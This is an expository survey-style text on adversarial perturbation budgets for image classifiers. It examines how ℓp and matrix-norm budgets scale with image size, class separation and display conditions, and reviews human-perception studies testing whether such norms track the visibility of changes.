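The radius cannot exceed λ/2, which was 0.10 in one model and 0.15 in the other. Increasing λ raises this limit but makes the model's description of each image cruder. The theory also assumes images have an ℓ2 norm of at most 1, so these radii are not comparable with the CIFAR-10 figures above. As with the Lipschitz certificates, the guarantee depends only on the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation.

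## Does the same budget mean the same thing on another dataset?

Hu and colleagues certified networks at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If spread evenly, a perturbation of that length changes each value by 0.65 levels on a CIFAR-10 image but by 0.09 levels on a colour ImageNet photograph at the usual input size of 224 × 224. The ImageNet guarantee is a seventh as large per value because the photograph has 49 times as many values.

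### How ℓp budgets scale with image size

Suppose every one of the d values in an image changes by the same amount a. The ℓp norm of the change is then

(a^p + … + a^p)^(1/p) = (d·a^p)^(1/p) = a·d^(1/p).

To allow the same change per value on images of every size, an ℓ1 budget has to grow in proportion to d and an ℓ2 budget in proportion to √d, while an ℓ∞ budget can stay the same. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) uses this rule to choose its budgets, εp = ε∞·d^(1/p). The table applies the rule to the two image sizes.

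| | 32 × 32 × 3 | 224 × 224 × 3 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of values, d | 3,072 | 150,528 | 49 |
| ℓ∞ norm if every value changes by 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 norm of the same change | 1.74 | 12.2 | 7 |
| ℓ1 norm of the same change | 96 | 4,722 | 49 |
| Root-mean-square change under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, in levels | 2.3 | 0.33 | 1/7 |

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues add that the rule preserves the average signal-to-noise ratio, ‖x‖₂/‖δ‖₂, so the scaled budget could correspond to a constant threshold of human perception. They don't claim that it does, and they leave to others the search for a norm that matches perception.

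The rule also assumes that the attacker spreads the change over the whole image. Turning one value from black to white has a norm of 1 for every p and every image size, so an ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker do this to 12 values in an image of any size. If we multiply the budget by 49 to allow the same evenly spread noise per value in a larger image, an attacker can instead turn 588 isolated values from black to white.

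Even for evenly spread noise, keeping the change per value constant doesn't keep the attack equally strong. To first order, an attack with an ℓp budget εp raises the loss by εp‖g‖q, where g is the gradient and 1/p + 1/q = 1. If a typical entry of the gradient has size |g|, then ‖g‖q is about d^(1/q)·|g|, and the predicted rise is

ε∞·d^(1/p) × d^(1/q)·|g| = ε∞·d·|g|,

whatever the value of p. In a new, untrained network, engineers usually choose the starting weights so that signals keep their strength from layer to layer. This makes |g| shrink as 1/√d, which leaves a predicted rise proportional to √d. The same change per value should then raise the loss seven times as much at 224 × 224 as at 32 × 32.

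Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this √d growth for many standard architectures before training. In their experiments, it persisted after ordinary and PGD training, but stronger gradient penalties weakened and eventually removed it. By the same calculation, ‖g‖₂ doesn't depend on d, so a fixed ℓ2 budget has the same predicted damage at every input size, while the change per value shrinks as d grows. For an untrained network, no choice of budget can hold both the predicted damage and the change per value constant.

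### The budgets in use

RobustBench's usual thresholds cover the CIFAR sets and ImageNet. For MNIST, the budgets come from individual papers and differ. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3, while *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) lists 0.1 as typical. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) gives budgets for three norms. The table shows how much change each budget allows if the attacker spreads it evenly over the image.

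| Dataset | Norm | Budget | Source | Change per value, in levels | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues | 76.5 | 8.4 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.1 | Yang and colleagues | 25.5 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | Croce and colleagues (RobustBench) | 8 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | Croce and colleagues (RobustBench) | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 12 | Tran and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.22 |
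| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | Croce and colleagues (RobustBench) | 4 | 6.1 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 0.25 | Tran and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet | ℓ1 | 6 | Tran and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.015 |

Tran and colleagues halved all three CIFAR budgets for ImageNet, citing RobustBench, whose ℓ∞ budget does fall from 8/255 to 4/255. Moving from CIFAR to ImageNet with half the budget divides the change per value by 2 for ℓ∞, by 14 for ℓ2 and by 98 for ℓ1.

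Tran and colleagues attacked three adversarially trained ImageNet networks with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks. Accuracy fell by 25 to 32 percentage points under the ℓ∞ budget and by only 3 to 5 points under the ℓ2 budget. On ImageNet, their ℓ∞ budget allows perturbations 23 times as long as their ℓ2 budget does, compared with 3.3 times on CIFAR-10, yet they treat weakness as a general drawback of ℓ2 attacks.

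The ℓ1 attack lowered accuracy by 9 to 26 points on the same networks, even though its budget averages a hundredth of a level per value. It could do so because an ℓ1 budget allows large changes in a few places, so the average change per value is a poor guide to what the budget permits.

### Spectral and nuclear budgets

For matrix norms, the right factor depends on the pattern of the perturbation. The next table shows how much each norm of one colour channel grows when the image goes from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 and the size of each pixel's change stays the same.

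| Change to the channel | Spectral | Frobenius | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel up by the same amount | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Random choice of up or down at each pixel | 2.6 | 7 | 18.5 |
| One pixel changed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For random noise on an n × n channel, the largest and the average singular value both grow as √n, so making n 7 times larger multiplies them by √7 ≈ 2.6. The nuclear norm is the sum of all n singular values, so it grows by a factor of 7 × √7 ≈ 18.5.

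So no single factor converts a spectral budget between the two image sizes. Multiplying a budget of 1 by 7 for the larger image keeps the allowed uniform shift at 8 levels but raises the allowed noise from about 22 levels to about 60. Multiplying it by 2.6 keeps the allowed noise the same but lowers the allowed shift to 3 levels.

A single factor can convert the budget between resolutions if the perturbation is enlarged along with the image. Repeating every pixel in a 7 × 7 block multiplies each singular value by 7, so the spectral, Frobenius and nuclear norms all grow sevenfold. Fresh noise generated at the higher resolution has a finer grain, so its norms scale differently.

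Image size may also explain why Kazemi and colleagues set the visibility threshold for their nuclear-norm attack ten times higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The larger images could account for the whole difference, since a factor of 10 lies between 7 and 18.5.

### Three ways to normalize a budget

Some papers remove the image size from the budget, for example by capping the average change. *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) uses the same budget, ‖δ‖₁/d ≤ 4/255, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This corresponds to an ordinary ℓ1 budget of 48 on CIFAR-10 and 2,361 on a 224 × 224 photograph, far above the 12 and 6 in the table of budgets.

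A cap on the average change alone would let the attacker turn 1.6% of the values from black to white, regardless of image size. Shirian and Vadaei prevent this by also limiting the change at each pixel. They draw these local limits at random from about 6 to 18 levels, averaging 12. Together, the two rules keep the root-mean-square change below about 8 levels.

Two perturbations can use the same normalized budget on the same image and still differ a lot in effect, because the attacker can choose where to make the changes. One attack moves more of the budget to the pixels with the largest gradients. It put 19% to 30% of the total change into the most sensitive tenth of the image, compared with about 11% for the attacks it was tested against. Across ten combinations of network and dataset, its success rate was 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points higher than that of the best competing attack.

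A second way is to set an ℓ2 budget of κ√d, which caps the root-mean-square change at κ. *When cheap gradients fail* (Li, Thapa and colleagues, 2026) uses this budget to study attacks on quantum classifiers, models that run on quantum circuits. An attacker has to estimate the gradient of such a model from repeated measurements. The paper's main result, how the number of measurements needed for an equally effective one-step attack grows with d, depends on the choice of scaling. Under its assumptions, the number grows as d² with a fixed budget and as d^(5/2) with a budget of κ√d.

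One of the two reasons Li and colleagues give for the √d is that if no value may change by more than an imperceptible amount κ, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation cannot exceed κ√d. This is correct, but a perturbation within that ℓ2 budget can still change some values by much more than κ. With κ = 8/255, the budget for a CIFAR-10 image is 1.74, which is just enough to turn three values from black to white.

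The other reason concerns automatic detection. If natural noise has a standard deviation of σ in each of an image's d values, its ℓ2 norm is nearly always close to σ√d. Li and colleagues conclude that a detector based on the ℓ2 norm could not tell a perturbation of that norm from noise. That would be true if the perturbation replaced the noise, but an attacker normally adds it to an image that is already noisy. The combined norm is then roughly √(σ²d + ε²) rather than σ√d, where ε is the norm of the perturbation.

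Natural noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 55.4σ, and Li and colleagues' bound implies that it exceeds 57.9σ at most 5% of the time. Adding a perturbation of length 55.4σ brings the total to about 78σ, so a program that could measure the noise accurately would flag the image. To keep the total below 57.9σ, the perturbation could be only about 17σ long. The same calculation for a 224 × 224 photograph gives about 44σ. The longest perturbation that avoids detection therefore grows by a factor of 2.6, which is less than a √d budget grows.

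*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that gradient-based attacks seem to become easier to detect as image resolution increases. It also calls the 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10 unrealistically strong, because even simple detection algorithms catch nearly all the altered images. Both findings concern detection by software, which can combine faint evidence from thousands of pixels in ways that a human viewer may not.

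A third way is to measure the perturbation relative to the image. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) uses the limit ‖δ‖₂/‖x‖₂ ≤ 0.10 on both CIFAR-10 and 224 × 224 ImageNet photographs. This sets the same minimum signal-to-noise ratio for every image, but it also makes the budget depend on brightness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit allows a root-mean-square change of 13 levels out of 255 in a uniform mid-grey picture, 2.6 in a dark picture with values of 0.1, and about 25 in a photograph of a white page.

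With up to 1,000 queries to the model, the best version of their attack fooled two CIFAR-10 networks 82% and 98% of the time and two ImageNet networks 55% and 81% of the time. The two ImageNet networks differ by 26 points, so differences between networks can easily hide any difference between datasets. The success rates therefore don't show whether the relative budget is equally demanding on both datasets.

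| Rule | What stays constant | Root-mean-square change allowed at 32 × 32, in levels | At 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 0.5 | total ℓ2 length | 2.3 | 0.33 |
| ‖δ‖₁/d ≤ 4/255, with local limits | largest average absolute change | up to about 8 | up to about 8 |
| ‖δ‖₂ ≤ κ√d, with κ = 8/255 | largest root-mean-square change | 8 | 8 |
| ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 0.10‖x‖₂ | largest change relative to the image | 13 for mid-grey, 2.6 for dark | 13 for mid-grey, 2.6 for dark |

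### Distance between classes

Rescaling a budget by the number of pixels can't account for how far apart the classes are. Yang and colleagues call a dataset r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. They left out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and a few very noisy images from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

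| Dataset | Typical ℓ∞ budget | Smallest distance between classes | Budget as a share of half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 29% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 66% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 6% |

The norm balls around two images start to overlap when ε exceeds half the distance between them, so that half-distance is the relevant comparison for ε. The usual budget is about 8/255 on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but this is two-thirds of the half-distance on SVHN and less than a third on CIFAR-10. A formula based only on d can't account for this difference, because images in the two datasets are the same size.

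Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for any r-separated dataset, meaning one where examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score. An unaltered example scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class. A perturbation of size r changes each score by at most 1, so the true class still has the lowest score after any perturbation smaller than r.

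The proof assumes that the classifier knows every possible member of each class, which no training set can provide. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements on existing images don't guarantee perfect results on new ones. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) adds that an image far from every other class can also be far from the rest of its own. Separation between classes therefore doesn't show how easily a classifier can learn the right label from examples.

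The ℓ∞ distance is also a crude measure of how different two images are. Two CIFAR-10 images are 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 levels, however similar the rest are. Larger images have more values that can differ by a lot. The percentage for Restricted ImageNet is also low in large part because its budget is small. At RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255, it would be 17%.

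Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, set the budget ε to half the smallest distance between classes. For CIFAR-10 this gives 27/255, more than three times the RobustBench value. They use this budget for random noise instead of attacks, and report the relative change in accuracy. For example, a network that scores 90% on clean images and 81% on noisy ones gets (81 − 90)/90 = −0.10.

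This budget has a clear interpretation, because a classifier could in principle lose no accuracy within it. It has nothing to do with visibility, as Siedel and colleagues say. On MNIST, the same rule would allow changes of about 94 levels.

### Easy and hard source images

The images that researchers choose to attack can matter as much as the dataset they come from. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, collected a million photographs from Flickr and kept the 434,337 that three networks all classified correctly. From these they built a set of more than 15,000 images that resist attack. Under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, or 2.6 levels, an undefended ResNet correctly classified 99.8% of one group of these robust images and 0% of a comparison group of non-robust images.

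The contrast is partly a result of selection, because Pestana and colleagues chose the images for their resistance and ResNet was one of the networks they used to choose them. MobileNet, ShuffleNet and MnasNet are a fairer test because they were not used in the selection. Under the same attack, they still classified 41% to 58% of the robust images correctly, and none of the other images. Resistance to attack is therefore partly a property of the image, and a defence tested on robust images will look much better than it is.

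Few papers would choose a set this extreme, but many attack a random sample of about 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) tested how much the sample matters. They used three methods to attack 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly, and recorded when a perturbation made for one network also fooled another. They then drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 photographs each. The highest and lowest samples differed by up to 12.5 percentage points in success rate, 1.01 in average ℓ2 norm and 8/255 in average ℓ∞ norm.

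The last figure equals the whole CIFAR-10 budget, but these figures are the extremes of 10,000 draws. Chance alone can explain the gap in success rates. If an attack works on half of all photographs, the success rate in a sample of 1,000 has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The highest and lowest rates in 10,000 such samples would be about 12 points apart. If two teams each drew one sample, their success rates would typically differ by only about 2 points.

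Other results from Ozbulak and colleagues are better evidence that some photographs are easier to attack. Ordinary noise or a change in contrast, within the same ℓ∞ limit of 38 levels, changed the label given by at least one network for about half of the 19,025 photographs. Attacks that started from these photographs transferred between networks far more often. Photographs also tended to need smaller perturbations when the network's top two labels had similar scores. A published success rate at a given ε therefore depends on how many such borderline photographs the sample contains.

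### Display size

The norm of a perturbation doesn't depend on how large the picture appears to the viewer. If a 32 × 32 image and a 224 × 224 image fill the same area of a screen, each pixel of the small image covers as much space as a 7 × 7 block of the large one. Random noise of 8 levels partly cancels within such a block, so the block's average changes by only about 8/7 ≈ 1.1 levels. A viewer too far away to see detail within the blocks will see much fainter noise on the large image, although both perturbations have the same ℓ∞ norm. A uniform shift of 8 levels doesn't cancel, so it looks equally strong on both images.

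Moving closer or zooming in makes the detail visible again without changing the norm. A budget meant to track visibility would therefore need to specify viewing distance and display size as well as the number of pixels.

Tran and colleagues noticed an effect of resolution in their own examples. The scattered dots from ℓ1 attacks were obvious on CIFAR images but much harder to see on ImageNet photographs. This is only their impression, and their ℓ1 budget for ImageNet was also half as large.

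*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) reports pilot data in which an ℓ2 budget of 5 was below the threshold at which people detected noise. That is ten times RobustBench's ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. On a 224 × 224 colour image, it is a root-mean-square change of 3.3 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale, compared with 23 levels on a CIFAR-10 image. The pilot result therefore can't justify an ℓ2 budget of 5 for small images.

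### Is the spectral norm penalty a universal standard?

Zhao and colleagues call the spectral norm penalty a "fair and universal standard" for comparing perturbations across point-cloud datasets. They liken it to the ℓp norms used for images, though those norms depend heavily on image size. The penalty avoids that problem because it depends only on the matrix A, not on the number of points or the object's overall size. For a stretched chair, by contrast, the ℓ2 norm of the points' displacements would grow by about 40% if the scanner recorded twice as many points, and would double if the chair were twice as large.

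But the penalty doesn't depend on the object's shape. Stretching an object vertically by a factor of 1.5 has a penalty of 1.5² − 1 = 1.25, whether the object is a sphere of radius 1 or a round plate of radius 1 and thickness 0.02 that lies flat. The sphere becomes egg-shaped, and its top moves by 0.5. The plate becomes 0.03 thick, and no point on it moves by more than 0.005. If the plate stands on its edge, the same stretch turns its circular outline into an obvious ellipse.

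The penalty is equal in all three cases because it depends on the stretch in every direction, including directions in which the object has almost no extent. A measure based on the object's own points would give them different values. If points are spread evenly over the sphere and over the two faces of the plate, the stretch increases the sum of squared distances between pairs of points by 42% for the sphere and by 0.025% for the flat plate. A dataset with many doors and curtains can therefore have the same average penalties as one full of rounded objects, even if its shapes have changed much less.

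The categories matter too, as they do for images, because the same change to a shape can alter the correct label in one dataset but not in another. For example, a bowl stretched upwards could count as a cup or a vase in ModelNet40, but mugs are the only similar vessels in the part of ShapeNet that Zhao and colleagues used.

Zhao and colleagues don't test their claim in the main text. They report penalty sizes there only for ModelNet40, and for ShapeNet they give only success rates. Their attack doesn't cap the penalty, so a success rate doesn't show how much distortion the attack needed.

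Only pure rotations can be compared at equal penalties, because their penalty is always zero. A single rotation fooled the four networks 74% to 83% of the time on ShapeNet, 4 to 10 percentage points less often for each network than on ModelNet40. This neither supports nor refutes the claim, since a fair measure of distortion need not predict how often an attack succeeds.

The gradient attack's results hint that the distortions may differ between the datasets. Raising the limit from 50 to 1,000 steps increased success against PointNet++ by 2.6 percentage points on ShapeNet and 0.8 on ModelNet40. Perhaps more of the ShapeNet objects needed heavy stretching, but confirming this would require their penalties.

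## Do people notice different changes at the same norm?

A norm budget can stand in for visibility only if people begin to notice every kind of change at about the same norm. Psychologists call the smallest change a person notices the just-noticeable difference, or JND. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) defines it as the smallest distortion that a random observer detects with a probability of 50%. The paper adds that the JND varies with display size, viewing distance, lighting and whether observers see one image or two, so a picture has no single JND. Under fixed conditions, though, we can still ask whether different changes become noticeable at the same norm.

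### A prediction that holds for every p

Sen and colleagues stated this assumption as a hypothesis that, for some p, every photograph x has a threshold r(x) such that a typical person sees no difference when ‖δ‖p is below r(x) and sees one when it is at or above r(x). Under this hypothesis, the threshold can differ between photographs, but not between kinds of change to the same photograph.

We can test this without knowing p. Suppose a perturbation changes s values by the same amount a and leaves the rest unchanged. Its ℓp norm is then a·s^(1/p), by the same rule as for evenly spread changes.

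If two such perturbations alter the same number of values in different places and both are just noticeable, the hypothesis requires a₁·s^(1/p) = a₂·s^(1/p), so a₁ = a₂ for any p. If people notice one at a smaller magnitude than the other, no ℓp norm fits.

A second prediction, which also holds for every p above zero, is that people should notice a perturbation at a smaller magnitude when it alters more values, because altering more values increases the norm at a given magnitude.

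### Three photographs and ten directions

Sen and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each in ten ways. The photographs were 299 × 299 pixels and familiar from earlier papers on adversarial examples.

| Change | Values altered |
|---|---|
| One red value at the centre | 1 |
| One red value at a random place | 1 |
| Red values scattered at random | 288 |
| All three colours of 96 scattered pixels | 288 |
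| Red values around the animal's eyes | 288 |
| All colours of a central 8 × 12 rectangle | 288 |
| All colours of a central 101 × 101 square | 30,603 |
| The whole picture | 268,203 |
| Fast gradient sign attack | up to 268,203 |
| PGD attack | up to 268,203 |

Each trial began with the original photograph. Participants pressed one arrow key to strengthen the change and another to weaken it, and submitted the picture when it looked just noticeably different. For the eight hand-made directions, each key press moved every chosen value by one level, upwards if the original was below 128 and downwards otherwise, so all values stayed in the valid range for 128 steps. For the two attacks, each press added 127.5 to the ℓ2 norm, or about a quarter of a level per value.

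Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Four of the 34 trials were attention checks in which the picture stayed the same until step 20 and then became very noisy. They kept only the 42 people who responded between steps 18 and 22 on all four checks.

### Where the norms fail

The table gives the median thresholds for six pairs of changes. Magnitudes are in levels out of 255.

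| Photograph | First change | Second change | Quantity | First median | Second median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Gradient sign attack | 96 scattered pixels | ℓ1 norm | 1,068,581 | 8,928 |
| Macaw | PGD attack | Whole picture | ℓ2 norm | 1,049 | 4,402 |
| Cat | 8 × 12 rectangle | 101 × 101 square | ℓ∞ norm | 35 | 12 |
| Cat | 288 scattered red values | 288 red values at the eyes | magnitude | 62 | 37 |
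| Panda | 288 scattered red values | 96 scattered pixels | magnitude | 57.5 | 31 |
| Panda | 101 × 101 square | Whole picture | magnitude | 6 | 9.5 |

Each of the first three rows is evidence against one norm. On the panda, the gradient sign attack became visible when it changed values by about 4 levels on average, while the scattered pixels had to change by 31. Because the attack changed so many more values, its ℓ1 norm at the threshold was about 120 times that of the scattered pixels. The ℓ0 count fails because it ignores the size of each change. If it were the right measure, changing 288 values would either always be visible or never be visible.

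The fourth row is evidence against every choice of p. Both changes to the cat alter 288 values, so switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 multiplies both thresholds by √288, and their ratio stays at 62/37 ≈ 1.7, as it does for every p above zero. People presumably look at a cat's eyes, but an ℓp norm doesn't depend on where the changed pixels are. The fifth row shows the same problem with colour, since people noticed changes to all three channels of a pixel sooner than changes to red alone.

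Giving pixels around the eyes more weight might fix the norm's failure in the fourth row, but it would not help with the sixth. There, one change affects only a central square covering 11% of the panda photograph, and the other makes the same change to the square while also changing the rest of the picture. A typical participant noticed the change to the square alone at 6 levels but the whole-picture change only at 9.5, so the additional changes made the result harder to see. A measure that never decreases as more values change cannot reproduce this, whatever weights it uses. Sen and colleagues suspect that the black-and-white panda made the edge of the square prominent.

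They ran nine statistical tests and required a p-value below 0.0011 in each, to keep the overall significance level at 1%. The weakest result, for the fifth row, had a p-value of 0.00021. They could have picked the most favourable pairs, but the design contains only 21 pairs of hand-made changes with equal counts, and multiplying the p-value for the cat's eyes (0.0000095) by 21 still gives only 0.0002.

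In the conference version of *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) showed that an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels can forbid a change people miss and permit one they notice. The budget forbids the small rectangle on the cat at 20 levels, although a typical participant would not notice it below 35 and the Inception V3 network classified the cat as a lynx at 20. It permits the gradient sign attack on the panda at 8 levels, although people noticed that attack at 4. Raising the budget enough to permit the rectangle would also permit much more visible noise, and lowering it to forbid the visible noise would also forbid more changes that people miss.

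Sen and colleagues did not test matrix norms, but the two blocks on the cat allow a rough check. If all the values in a block moved the same way, the spectral, Frobenius and nuclear norms of each colour channel would all equal the magnitude times the square root of the area. Each norm would be 343 for the rectangle and 1,212 for the square, so all three would be wrong by the same factor of 3.5. In the experiment, values on either side of 128 moved in opposite directions, so the true figures will differ.

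### Histograms, structure and network features

The same thresholds can test any distance between images, and Sen and colleagues tried three more.

Earth mover's distance is the least total movement that turns one histogram into another. Applied to pixel values, it ignores position, so shuffling every pixel of the cat image would produce a distance of zero. In that image, the whole-picture change reached a far larger distance before people noticed it than the small rectangle did.

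The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small windows of two images and is a common measure of the quality lost in compression. For a window with mean μ and standard deviation σ in the original, μ′ and σ′ in the altered image, and covariance c between them, it is the product of three terms:

- luminance, (2μμ′ + C₁)/(μ² + μ′² + C₁)
- contrast, (2σσ′ + C₂)/(σ² + σ′² + C₂)
- structure, (c + C₃)/(σσ′ + C₃)

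The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are near zero. Identical windows score 1. Without the constants, brightening a window with a mean of 100 by 10 levels lowers the score only to 0.995. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10 lowers it to 0.67 in a fairly smooth window, where σ = 10, and to 0.98 in a busy one, where σ = 50. So SSIM can give equal pixel errors very different scores, and in theory these differences are in a sensible direction. But on the panda, the gradient sign attack and the whole-picture change reached the threshold at clearly different values of 1 − SSIM.

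For the third measure, Sen and colleagues computed the ℓ2 distance between the two images' features, the 2,048 values in the last hidden layer of Inception V3. For the macaw image, the median distance at the threshold was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for PGD. This was a hard test for network features because both attacks had targeted Inception V3, so it is unsurprising that PGD changed that network's features a lot before people noticed anything. Features from another network might have done better.

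### Why the ℓ3 norm varied least

None of the measures gave a constant threshold, but the ℓ3 norm came closest. The next table shows why, using the median magnitudes for five changes to the panda. The gradient sign row assumes that the attack moved every value equally.

| Change to the panda | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ3 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 288 scattered red values | 16,560 | 976 | 380 | 57.5 |
| 96 scattered pixels | 8,928 | 526 | 205 | 31 |
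| 101 × 101 square | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 | 6 |
| Whole picture | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 | 9.5 |
| Gradient sign attack | 1,068,581 | 2,063 | 257 | 4 |
| Largest divided by smallest | 285 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 14 |

People tolerate larger changes to each value when fewer values change. Thresholds in ℓ∞ are therefore highest for sparse changes, because ℓ∞ measures only the largest change to any value. ℓ1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, so its thresholds are highest for changes that cover the picture. With an exponent around 3, thresholds depend less on how many values change.

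Sen and colleagues measured this differently in 2019. For each photograph, they divided the distance at every threshold by the photograph's distance from an all-black image, pooled the results over participants and directions, and took the standard deviation. They ranked the distance measure with the smallest standard deviation as the best.

A measure can score well on this criterion just because its values are small. Suppose two changes become visible at 5% and 10% of the photograph's norm, which gives a standard deviation of 0.025. Squaring the norm changes these thresholds to 0.0025 and 0.01 and lowers the standard deviation to less than 0.004. But the thresholds now differ by a factor of four instead of two, so the squared norm is the worse model of vision. The comparison between ℓ3 and unrelated measures such as 1 − SSIM therefore means little.

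The 2020 paper replaced the criterion with the largest median threshold divided by the smallest, which would be 1 for a perfect measure.

| Photograph | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ3 | ℓ∞ | Earth mover's | 1 − SSIM | Features, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 73,853 | 142.6 | 17.8 | 14 | 68,457 | 27,913 | 512 |
| Macaw | 49,559 | 95.7 | 11.9 | 14.3 | 48,210 | 56,933 | 683 |
| Cat | 46,460 | 89.7 | 11.2 | 14 | 42,919 | 11,786 | 381 |

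(The paper prints 499,559 for the macaw's ℓ1 ratio, but the ℓ2 and ℓ3 ratios beside it imply 49,559.) By this standard, ℓ3 does best on two photographs and ℓ∞ does best on the panda, but even these are wrong by a factor of more than ten.

These ratios depend heavily on which directions the experiment included. For ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3, the extremes on the panda are the whole-picture change and a change to a single red value. The published ratios imply a median threshold of about 34 levels for the single value, but this excludes the trials in which people reached 128 levels without seeing anything and gave up, about half of the single-value trials across the three photographs. Without the single-value changes, the spread in ℓ3 could be much smaller, as it is for the five changes in the earlier table. If the experiment had included only the gradient sign attack and the whole-picture change, every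 norm would have given a ratio of about 2.4, since both changes alter nearly every value.

The best exponent also depends on which two changes are compared, so the exact figure of 3 does not mean much. The scattered pixels and the square would have equal norms at p ≈ 2.8, the scattered pixels and the gradient sign attack at p ≈ 3.3, and the scattered red values and the whole picture at p ≈ 3.8.

Still, vision scientists have found exponents in this range. In *Summation of perceptual cues in natural visual scenes* (2008), To, Lovell and colleagues asked people to rate how different two photographs looked, on a scale where a standard pair counted as 20. Some pairs differed in one respect, such as an object's colour, and others in two. The formula (R₁^m + R₂^m)^(1/m), where R₁ and R₂ are the ratings for the separate changes, predicted the combined rating best with m = 2.84. Two changes rated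 20 each should therefore get a combined rating of about 25, far less than their sum of 40. The paper also cites exponents of about 3.5 for detecting striped patterns and 4 for objects in natural scenes.

Their experiment combined people's ratings of whole changes rather than raw pixel differences, so it doesn't show that the ℓ3 norm of the pixels is a good budget. But it does make the result of Sen and colleagues seem less likely to be due to chance in the choice of three photographs.

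### A database of rated attacks

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, ran six attacks at five strengths on each of 12 ImageNet photographs, producing 360 adversarial images. Eighteen people viewed each one beside its original in a laboratory with controlled lighting and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

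The researchers then checked how well fifteen fidelity measures and three ℓp norms predicted the average ratings. Rank correlation depends only on whether a measure puts the images in the same order as the ratings. Linear correlation shows how closely its scores match the ratings after a smooth curve has converted one scale to the other. The table gives absolute values.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
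|---|---|---|
| Most apparent distortion (MAD) | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| **ℓ2 norm** | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| Visual saliency index (VSI) | 0.955 | 0.876 |
| Gradient similarity (GSIM) | 0.954 | 0.835 |
| Feature similarity, with colour (FSIMc) | 0.944 | 0.900 |
| Feature similarity (FSIM) | 0.943 | 0.891 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 0.942 | 0.858 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
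| Noise quality measure (NQM) | 0.936 | 0.942 |
| Weighted signal-to-noise ratio (WSNR) | 0.936 | 0.941 |
| Visual information fidelity (VIF) | 0.932 | 0.925 |
| VIF, pixel version | 0.925 | 0.913 |
| Visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) | 0.917 | 0.923 |
| **ℓ0 count** | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| Information fidelity criterion (IFC) | 0.914 | 0.922 |
| Universal quality index (UQI) | 0.907 | 0.901 |
| **ℓ∞ norm** | 0.645 | 0.517 |

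Fezza and colleagues concluded that ℓp norms are unsuitable and that fidelity measures are a solid alternative. Their result for ℓ∞, the norm used in the most common budgets, supports this conclusion, but their result for ℓ2 does not. In rank correlation, ℓ2 did better than thirteen of the fifteen fidelity measures, including SSIM, and tied with PSNR. They tied because, for images of equal size, PSNR is the ℓ2 norm on a reversed logarithmic scale. PSNR's higher linear correlation comes from that scale rather than from a model of human vision.

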